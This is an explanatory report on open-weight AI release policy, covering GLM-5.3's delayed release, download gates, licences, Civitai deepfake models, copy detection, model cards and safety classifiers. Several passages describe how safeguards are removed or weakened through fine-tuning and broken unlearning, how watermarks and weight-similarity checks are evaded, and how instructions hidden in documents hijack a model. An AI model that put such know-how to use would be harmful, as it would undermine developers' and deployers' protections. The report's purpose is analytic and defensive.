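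Developers would do better to give a few outside testers full access to the weights in a secure setting while ordinary customers use the hosted version. The testers would look for the worst that someone could do with the model and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, which requires access to the weights. Because a few experts can't reproduce the habits of a million users, developers would use customers' requests to learn how often people attempt harmful uses.

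### A date or a condition

Z.ai said on the first day that its delay would last about two weeks, and it released the weights exactly two weeks later. One would expect this timing if the tests had gone well, but also if nobody had intended them to affect the date. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed the date without knowing which result would have made Z.ai wait longer.

A condition for release is harder to satisfy just by waiting. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once maintainers had fixed 80% of the critical flaws it had reported, or once an outside team had failed to raise the model's hacking ability by more than a stated amount through fine-tuning. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, the first promise would have meant waiting about 139 days. Few companies would willingly wait that long to release a model that rivals may match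 within months.

Fixed dates do help defenders plan. A bank that knows when the weights will come out can schedule staff for that week and put off other work. If release depended only on conditions, the bank might get little warning. Conditions can also be so vague that a developer can always claim to have met them, or so strict that it can use them to avoid ever releasing the weights. A developer could combine dates and conditions by setting an earliest release date and publishing the conditions it must meet first. If it had not met them by then, it would have to explain why and set another date.

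### When a rival publishes first

Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its release schedule, so OpenAI no longer controlled access to a model of that size. A company with commercial competitors runs the same risk and may also lose customers. But even after a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, the developer can use the rest of its delay to correct faults in its own.

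How much delaying GLM-5.3 could have achieved depends on which models the public already had. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 level with the open-weight Kimi K3 on a general index of AI ability. In Z.ai's own tests of finding flaws, K3 scored 80.0%, slightly below GLM-5.3's 84.5%. An attacker who only wanted help finding flaws therefore already had a good substitute.

The gap in exploiting flaws was much wider. K3 scored 32.2 on ExploitBench, compared with GLM-5.3's 54.4. In tests by the American and British institutes, K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models reached it in an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page when he warned that such open-weight models would speed up threats. His company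 sells a closed alternative, but the ExploitBench scores give his view some support. For two weeks, attackers who needed to run a model privately had to use a noticeably weaker one.

Competition limits how long a single developer will wait, but faster repairs can also reduce risk. The formula depends only on the ratio of *d* to *T*, so halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the delay. If maintainers fixed half the flaws in 30 days instead of 60, they would complete 28% of the repairs in two weeks instead of four. Developers can help speed up repairs by checking findings before they report them and paying people to review the fixes. Lucas Holt, whose message Stanley quotes with approval, asked anyone who makes an AI-discovered flaw public to use the same AI to write a possible patch.

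## Download gates, licences and hosting platforms

When Z.ai's two-week delay ended, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Hugging Face's record, *GLM-5.3*, lists the model as not gated, so people did not have to apply for access or give a reason. However, Z.ai attached a licence with a condition for very large hosting companies.

Developers use download gates to limit who gets a model and licences to limit what people do with it. A developer can enforce a gate on its own only until the first approved person downloads the model. After that, enforcement depends on that person's discretion, the platforms that store copies, the companies that build products with the model, and the firms that own the computers it runs on.

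### How a gated download works

On Hugging Face, a developer can require people to apply before they see a model's files. A demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses this feature to reproduce the application form for Z.ai's security partners. Visitors log in, read the conditions and apply, and someone reviews each request by hand.

Many gates are looser. Some only require visitors to accept the terms, which gives the developer a name and email address that may be false. Researcher-only gates require a university address or a list of publications. An identity check makes it harder for applicants to lie about who they are, but it can't establish what they will do with the model. Strict checks take staff time and favour applicants from well-known institutions over others, such as independent researchers in countries the reviewers know little about.

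### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research only and decided case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried copies or links, but people who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

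Meta's reviewers may have done their job well. A gate fails if a single approved person leaks the file, so the risk grows with the number of people approved. Suppose each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights. Then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a gate can protect a small trial among trusted testers much better than it can protect a general release to researchers.

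A developer can try to lower *p* by marking each copy. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, hidden signals in a model, that can identify a single copy. If each recipient got a slightly different file, the developer could trace a leaked copy to its source, and recipients who knew this might be more careful. The developer still couldn't recall the leaked file, and two recipients who compared their copies might find the marks and remove them.

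### What a gate does after a leak

Once a torrent is circulating, a determined person can ignore the gate. The gate may still stop casual users, who would have to hear about the leak, find a working link, trust a file from strangers and get it running without the developer's instructions. These obstacles probably deterred many people who were only curious in early 2023, but they deter fewer once someone packages the model in a program that installs with a click.

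Respectable companies also tend to avoid leaked weights because they have no licence to use them. Some restrictions on a leaked model therefore remain, but they mostly affect people who were unlikely to cause serious harm with it.

A download gate also gives the developer a list of people who obtained the model properly. Even if the model leaks, the developer can write to them about any dangerous flaw it finds. Z.ai has no such list for GLM-5.3, so it would have to post a warning and hope that users see it.

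### Locks that stay on after the download

Researchers have looked for restrictions that would keep working after someone downloads a model. In split deployment, the developer releases most of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers, so nobody can run the whole model without connecting to those servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model. Researchers do not understand well how much harder this becomes with larger models or when the developer hides more layers. Split deployment is also slow, because the user's computer has to exchange data with the server for each token a language model generates.

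Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which would exclude many of the people open weights are supposed to help. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, could let a developer publish an encrypted model and keep control over the inputs. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, but GLM-5.3 has roughly ten thousand times as many.

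Even if these methods worked well, a model released this way would not be open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues discuss the methods as possible intermediate steps before a full release.

### What licences can forbid

A licence gives people permission to use a model on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than credit to the original creator. Licences written for AI models often also restrict how the model can be used. For example, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes Google's licence for its Gemma models, which prohibited using them to make pornography and required anyone who shared a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, to include the licence.

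Licence terms that restrict use mainly affect organisations with something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read a licence before the bank builds on a model, because the developer could sue and the bank's customers might hear about it. A fraudster will ignore the licence, and the developer can't sue someone it can't identify. Fraud is already a crime, so a licence that also forbids it adds very little. Use restrictions matter more for conduct that is harmful but legal where a company operates, such as selling an app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs in a country that hasn't banned it.

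Public cases of a developer suing over harmful use of an open-weight model are hard to find. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and Meta called the work unauthorised, but it could not cut off access by closing an account and had little prospect of winning a lawsuit in China. Meta's takedown requests after the LLaMA leak were a form of enforcement, but they targeted people who distributed the weights, not anyone who had used them to do harm.

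Some developers have since dropped use restrictions. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta both switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while leading Chinese developers made their licences stricter. Most of the new Chinese conditions are about money. Anyone who sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, or offers to fine-tune it for customers, needs a commercial agreement. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires an agreement from companies above a certain revenue, but its M3 licence also lists prohibited uses.

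### GLM-5.3's security review

Z.ai's condition is unusual because it mentions security. Earlier GLM models, including GLM-5.2, used the MIT licence. The GLM-5.3 licence follows MIT closely but adds a clause, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. The clause applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason.

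In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian firm noze explains the licence's definitions, based on its reading of the licence file. A Model as a Service business lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes companies that build the model into a specific product feature or only pass requests on to a model someone else hosts. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence and no review.

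The clause therefore applies to a few very large companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. They would have to take it seriously, since they have lawyers and large assets and couldn't host GLM-5.3 secretly. But they are also among the hosts most likely to check their customers and watch for abuse already. A specialist hosting firm with $1 billion in revenue can offer the model to anyone without a review, and attackers who want a careless host will look for one among the smaller firms.

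It is also unclear what a company has to do to pass. Z.ai might ask how the host detects attempts to write attack software, or it might look mainly at how the host protects the weights, which would be pointless for a file that anyone can download. Brand and Lambert add that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", whereas the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law. The clause also gives Z.ai a commercial advantage, because Z.ai could delay approving its largest potential competitors in selling access to GLM-5.3.

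Z.ai wrote the clause into the licence, which is evidence that it adopted the practice. There is no public sign yet that a company has passed or failed the review, or that a host has changed its safeguards because of it.

### How licence terms disappear downstream

A use restriction can affect people who are willing to obey it only if they know about it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licences as models pass from developers into software. They collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025. They then searched Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.

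A file can contain a model's name without the program using the model, since the name might be in a comment. So the team analysed the structure of the code and checked it against a list of 11,000 patterns that programs use to run models. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models. The team then scanned each project for licence files and compared its licences with those of the models it used.

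In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with AI-specific licences kept the terms. Projects kept copyleft licences, which require people who build on the work to share theirs on the same terms, in 25.3% of cases, perhaps partly because programmers have known copyleft for decades.

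The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues concluded that these usually require an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence, and they counted a project without those terms as a violation. But many projects contain only code that fetches a model from Hugging Face, which displays the model's licence. A programmer can reasonably put the MIT licence on such code without claiming that it covers the model. Without this type of conflict, the violation rate would fall to about 5%. Under the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which doesn't cover AI-specific terms, the rate for the same links is 3.2%.

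The team acknowledges that compatibility depends on legal interpretation, and thinks there would be more violations under a stricter reading. Whichever reading is right, the 0.4% figure shows that someone who finds a model through a piece of software will rarely see its use restrictions there.

Carelessness probably explains more of this than evasion does, because most programmers could easily have complied. In 86.4% of the conflicts, the team's software could suggest a licence that would have made the project compliant.

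Licence terms can also loosen when people modify a model and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found 162 types of licence on Hugging Face. When a modified model's licence differed from the original's, the change was usually from restrictive commercial terms, such as those for Llama and Gemma, towards permissive or copyleft ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Tse and colleagues also warn that use restrictions don't reliably survive when people re-upload modified models.

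Missing licence terms don't show that a model was misused. A student who leaves the Gemma terms out of a homework project breaks a rule but harms no one. Losing the terms could lead to harm if a company, unaware of a restriction, did something it would otherwise have avoided, but licence files can't show how often that happens.

### Deepfake models on Civitai

A hosting platform can act faster than a developer enforcing a licence, because it can delete a listing or close an account under its own rules without going to court. The effect depends on what those rules forbid and whether the platform enforces them.

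The best evidence comes from image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. People usually make these by training a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes a large model's behaviour without altering its weights. The large models were mainly versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open-weight image models. Training a LoRA of a person takes as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

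The team first looked at Civitai, a site for sharing image models that had 23.2 million monthly visits by April 2024, according to LA Weekly. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. Some depicted people who weren't famous, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, the team checked names and descriptions by hand and found about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women.

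For ethical reasons the team generated no images, so they used tags and descriptions to judge what the models were for. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicitly sexual tag. Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context. The rules didn't prohibit the models themselves, so an uploader could post a model that produced nude pictures of an actress and advertise it with pictures of her fully dressed.

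Hugging Face's stricter rules banned content published without the consent of the people it depicted. In the second sample, about 4% of the models from Hugging Face and 18% of those from Civitai were of real people. The rules may not explain this difference, because the two sites attract different users and the team selected the models differently on each. Hugging Face still had nearly 200 models of real people, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined.

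Civitai was much stricter about children. The team found no models for making realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. A platform can evidently keep out a category of model by checking uploads before publishing them. People who make such material may also avoid public sites.

Banning the busiest uploaders would probably not have been enough. One user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, but this was less than 3% of the total, and 1,397 users had posted only one each.

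### What happened after Civitai changed its rules

Payment firms had more influence on Civitai than the developers of the image models did. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site first restricted some sexual content, stopped people from earning money with depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. These changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor, which stopped handling its payments on 23 May 2025, according to LA Weekly.

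That month Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai said in its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), that it needed to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Users had begun saving the models before the ban. They organised on the chat service Discord, and Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing their files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited them. That is about one-seventh as many as the "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai.

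Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 under pressure from payment firms.

Some of the trade seems to have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) counted how often people on 4chan mentioned models, guides and other resources for making sexual images of others without their consent. Mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the paper suggests that Civitai's ban may have pushed people to the forum. But the rise came two months after that ban and in the same weeks as Tensor.Art's restrictions, so those restrictions may have mattered more. The timing could also be a coincidence.

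A 4chan user says that a popular maker of LoRAs shares them only by torrent "because he is American". If this is right, fear of the law has changed how he distributes the models but hasn't stopped him.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that nearly all the sexual models people shared on 4chan came through a single archive site, which collects models that other platforms have removed. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original platform at least once but were still available to download. This figure isn't a survival rate for deleted models, because forum users tend to link to copies that still work, and a model that vanished completely would never appear in the sample. The paper recommends that platforms concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, which seems right, since a model that never appears on a public site can't be archived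 from it.

Finding these archives takes little skill. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models adapted for harmful purposes, cites a public list of Civitai mirrors and a guide to finding deleted models.

The ban may still have had some effect. A site with millions of visitors, a search box and example pictures makes a model easy to find for people who weren't looking for it, whereas a 4chan thread serves people who already want one. Nearly all committed users may therefore have moved to other sites, but far fewer casual users. Testing this would require counting downloads across all these sites before and after May 2025, which nobody appears to have done. Those counts still wouldn't show how many pictures people made, because they make them on their own computers.

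Pressure from payment firms works only on sites that need to take card payments, not on torrents or free archives. It also led Civitai to remove harmless portraits along with the abusive models, on terms set by companies that aren't accountable to the people in the pictures.

### Recognising a copy

A platform can recognise and block an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes. The users who moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face wanted to preserve them, so they probably left the files unchanged. If Civitai had shared a list of the models' hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked most of the copies automatically.

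Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so platforms need other methods for altered copies. One is to compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so a modified copy stays close to its parent. If *w* is the list of weights in the original and *w*′ the list in the suspected copy, a simple measure of similarity is

(*w* · *w*′) / (|*w*| |*w*′|).

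The result is close to 1 for a lightly fine-tuned copy and close to 0 for a model trained separately. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple version by rearranging the model's internal units without changing what it does. Researchers have developed statistical tests that are harder to evade. Casper and colleagues note that such methods can reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. Models made by merging several others or by distillation are still difficult to place.

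Comparing every pair among the 1.6 million models that Jewitt and colleagues recorded would take about 1.3 trillion comparisons. But a platform checking only whether an upload descended from one of 100 dangerous models would need 100 comparisons per upload.

A developer can also watermark its model before release to make copies recognisable. It can train the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern to the weights. A secret phrase lets the developer test a service without seeing its files. Z.ai, for example, could use one to check whether a hosting company was selling access to GLM-5.3 without the required review. But Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression can make current watermarks undetectable. A false match could also lead a platform to delete someone's legitimate work.

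Developers seem to have taken little interest in these techniques. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for 16 families of open-weight models (ten of widely downloaded language models and six of image or video models) and found no mention of the techniques. The developers may have used some without saying so, because a secret phrase would be less useful if everyone knew about it.

Identifying a model does not reveal who is using it. A watermark can prove that a file on Hugging Face is derived from Llama, but nobody will test a copy on a private computer unless the police seize the computer.

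### Laptops and rented servers

The last chance to enforce a restriction is at the computer that runs the model, and whether anyone else controls that computer depends largely on the model's size. The memory a model needs is roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each. People can compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely, but this makes its answers worse. According to IlSoftware.it, the model uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token. This reduces computation, but all the parameters still have to be available. The following table draws on Hawkins and colleagues for the image model and on Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* for the rest.

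| Task | Memory | Suitable machine | Outsider who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a LoRA for an image model | 24 GB | Personal computer with a good graphics card | None |
| Running GLM-5.3, most compressed version | 217 GB | Expensive workstation | None |
| Running GLM-5.3, moderately compressed | 467 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB, for a little over €10,000 | None |
| Running GLM-5.3, uncompressed | 1,508 GB | Server with several specialised processors | Usually a cloud company |

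Nobody can enforce restrictions on an image model once its files are on someone's computer, so efforts to curb deepfakes have centred on the sites that distribute the models. Most people need a company's servers to run the largest language models, so Tse and colleagues consider identity checks and monitoring by platforms and hosts to be among the main controls that remain.

Cloud companies differ in how much they can see of their customers' activity. A company that sells access to GLM-5.3 receives every prompt, while one that rents out bare machines knows who pays and how much computing they use, but normally doesn't know what they are running. The company renting out machines could verify its customers' identities and respond to complaints, but it would have trouble noticing that a customer was preparing an attack.

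Misusers can also switch hosts, so a host that doesn't check its customers carefully will attract the people other hosts turn away. A developer could try to prevent this by using its licence to require every host to monitor use, whatever the host's size. Z.ai's clause leaves out smaller hosts. Moonshot already requires hosting companies to sign an agreement for Kimi K3, so it could ask for monitoring then.

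High hardware costs protect less than they seem to, even without a careless host. Anyone could already use GLM-5.3 through a cheap subscription, so the main reason to buy the equipment is to avoid the provider's rules, and €10,000 is not much for a criminal group that expects to earn far more from one successful break-in. Smaller models can run on cheaper hardware. GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion parameters, so at five bits each it would fit into about 200 gigabytes. On 2 September 2026, according to noze, it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

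## Documentation and safety tools published with the model

When a company runs a downloaded model on its own server, no provider monitors it, so the company has to notice for itself if its chatbot starts giving dangerous advice. Much of what the company knows about the model comes from what the developer published with the weights, usually a model card and sometimes a safety classifier, a separate model that flags harmful text.

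Someone who intends harm can ignore the model card and run the model without the safety classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes add-on safeguards as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and as components that other companies can build into their products.

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what a reader does. The deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) might add a filter, retest the model after altering it, or choose another model. First, the developer has to find the hazard and describe it clearly, and the deployer has to read the description before launch.

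### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

A pharmacy chain that wants a chatbot for its customers might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on 5,000 past conversations in which staff answered questions about prescriptions, side effects and opening hours. The resulting chatbot sounds like a helpful pharmacist, but it may also be more likely than the original model to tell a distressed customer how much of a medicine would be fatal.

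Nobody at the company intended this. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to answer the way its examples do, and in these examples the staff nearly always helped. Because a model's tendency to refuse is general, weakening it for one kind of question can weaken it for others, and nothing in the pharmacy's data counteracts this.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that models with safety training, including Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on common, harmless datasets. Tse and colleagues cite this result as a reason to treat accidental damage as a risk separate from misuse.

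Later work suggests that very little training can be enough. Tse and colleagues also describe research on unlearning, a family of methods meant to make a trained model forget hazardous knowledge. Researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning the models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject, and the pharmacy chain has 5,000 examples.

A company that trains on raw chat logs could also unknowingly include a few harmful exchanges, which do more damage than harmless ones.

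These experiments measured how models answered test requests. They do not show how many companies have launched a chatbot with weakened refusals, or whether such a chatbot has harmed anyone. A pharmacy's customers mostly ask about prescriptions, so weakened refusals in its chatbot could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Testing the altered model

The pharmacy chain could find the fault by sending its chatbot harmful requests before launch, but a short test can easily miss it. Suppose the altered model complies with 5% of such requests. The chance that it refuses every one of *n* independent test requests is

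0.95^*n*.

If a model fails on 5% of requests, a company that tries 20 has about a 36% chance of seeing no failures. With 60 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. More generally, if a model passes *n* varied tests without a failure, the company can be roughly 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, that limit is 1%.

Few pharmacies employ someone who can write 300 realistic harmful requests. The developer has probably written thousands, and could publish a suitable set along with the original model's results. The pharmacy could then run the same requests on its own version and compare the results to see whether its training had made the model less safe.

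To help with this, a model card would need more than a general statement that fine-tuning may affect safety. The table below lists some of what it could contain.

| Information in the model card | How the pharmacy chain could use it |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates before and after fine-tuning on a named harmless dataset | Estimate how much damage its own training might do |
| A set of test requests, with settings and original scores | Run the same test on its altered version |
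| Whether the scores come from the model alone or from a service with filters | Decide whether it must add a filter to get similar results |
| Hazardous subjects that the developer removed from the training data | Judge what a customer could learn if the refusals failed |
| Whether the model reasons at length before answering, and what monitors check | Decide what its own monitoring should cover |
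| Known faults, listed by version | Decide when to install a replacement |

Information about filters matters because many people try a model on the developer's website before they download it. Solaiman and colleagues note that an interface can hide content filters, giving users a false impression of how the model itself performs. A company that liked the cautious answers on the website might get less cautious ones from the copy it downloads.

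Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a harmful plan could appear there while the final answer looks innocent. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that the model card state whether the safety monitor reads the whole chain or only the answer, and what risk remains.

The entry on training data could be the most reassuring in the table. In the biology experiments, models trained on filtered data had no hidden knowledge that unrelated fine-tuning could bring back. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into filtering, but the UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that the public did not know the details of their methods or how well they worked.

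### What developers wrote in 32,000 model cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. About 43% of the platform's 74,970 models had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads.

The team used keywords to identify which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained. The results below are for all cards and for the 100 most downloaded models with cards.

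| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had made a model but described its flaws much less often. The gap was growing, as training sections became more common by about 0.2 percentage points a week while most other sections became rarer. This may be partly because of who was joining the platform. A student who uploads a homework model can easily list the training settings but may never have tested the model for flaws.

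A section may also lack the information its heading suggests. Liang and colleagues found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, equivalent to about 4% of all cards. Developers who gave results tended to report one average for a whole test, which can hide poor performance for a particular group of people. Of the sections on a model's uses, 8.1% discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

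Keyword searches can miss a warning under an unusual heading and don't show whether a warning is true. The figures are also old. Hugging Face has since grown to well over a million models, and large developers now publish long technical reports with their main releases. The study is a better guide to the habits of small developers, who make most of the modified copies, than to what OpenAI or Alibaba publishes today.

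One of its incidental findings suggests a remedy. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched text that model-building software had inserted automatically, so these developers disclosed their emissions because the software did it for them. Fine-tuning software could also report changes in refusals automatically, by running a short safety test before and after training and adding both scores to the new model's card. The pharmacy chain would then learn about the damage without having to know to look for it.

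### The experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how people use a model. They picked 42 popular models that had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A researcher on the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging almost 600 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team posted 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

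Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so the team also followed 92 similar models that received no new card. The estimated effect of a card is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

effect = (new cards, after − before) − (no new cards, after − before).

For the 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without, so the cards had no visible effect. For the other 16, downloads rose by 29.0%, with a wide uncertainty range of 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

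Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after each batch, and the holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. With so few models, a couple that happened to become popular could account for much of the difference, and the team calls for larger studies.

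Even a clear rise in downloads would not show whether a model card affected harm. A card that explains how to run a model makes it easier to use for everyone, including people with bad intentions. A good warning might lower downloads, for instance if a clinic learns from it that the model gives unreliable doses. To measure an effect on safety, researchers could give one group of deployers a card with a warning about fine-tuning and another group the same card without it, then compare how many in each group test their altered model or add a filter. This would still measure behaviour rather than harm, but the behaviour is more closely related to harm than downloading is.

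### Safety results for Chinese models

In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of the safety results available for Chinese models. The firm reviewed 857 releases by nine leading companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies had made such results available at or before launch for only nine releases, about 1%.

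In 22 of the 31 cases, the results came after launch. The timing matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A deployer that downloads a model on the first day may build a product on it before the results appear, and nobody can withdraw the weights if the results are bad.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that a company had trained a model to be safe did not count. The firm also did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that published ten sizes of one model and reported tests only for the largest would score one out of ten.

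That rule lowers the percentage, but it suits deployers because a pharmacy, for example, is more likely to run a small version than the largest one, and the two may refuse different requests. The rule also means that 3.6% can't be read as the share of important models with published tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and divide their releases differently. The count also includes hosted models, and 116 of the 857 releases were research models.

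SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The companies may have tested some of these privately, which would have helped them decide what to release but would not help a deployer. There were no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major models, but nobody knows how they would score if SemiAnalysis also counted every small version of their models.

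Regulation may partly explain why some Chinese developers don't publish risk assessments. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Indian Express, China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's abilities. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Chinese companies treated the weights they published on international platforms as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals.

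The count ended just before several changes. In October Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights, and in December DeepSeek promised to say in its model cards which risks it had evaluated. A new count would show whether such disclosures have spread beyond a few flagship models.

What these companies publish affects many people who never chose a Chinese model directly. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports on a Stanford analysis in which 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. Someone who fine-tunes one of these base models can describe their own changes but not tests that the original developer never published.

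### What a transparency score measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), covers a wider range of information. Developers get one point for each specified fact they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek 4 of the first 15 points, which all concern training data.

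DeepSeek earned two points for explaining where its machine-written training data came from and what it was for. It earned two more for saying how and why it cleaned its data. The company said it used filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, personal information and possible copyright infringement. It got no point for technique, because it did not explain how the filters worked.

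A deployer could learn from this that DeepSeek filters its data, but not whether the model still has hazardous biological knowledge, because the company's statement on filters does not mention biology. The score reflects that gap only indirectly, since a point for naming a web crawler would raise DeepSeek's total as much as a point for explaining its filters.

A point also doesn't mean that the developer behaved well. One indicator covers how much the people who write training data earn and what protections they have, and Stanford CRFM will award the point to a developer that discloses it doesn't know. This is reasonable in a measure of openness, but a high score is not a sign of a safe model.

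Deployers can use outside tests to learn what the developer's documentation leaves out. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help write software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. In a hijacking attack, instructions hidden in a document or web page cause a model to act for the attacker.

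A pharmacy chain whose chatbot reads letters that customers upload might care more about hijacking than exploits, so an overall safety verdict would not help it much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* places open models far behind on safety in general, which is a fair warning but gives a deployer no way to choose among them.

### Safety classifiers released beside the model

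Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models that classify text. Llama Guard labels a user's request or another model's answer as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes its own policy, and the model reasons about whether text breaks it. A pharmacy, for example, could write a policy that allows frank talk about side effects but forbids advice on overdoses.

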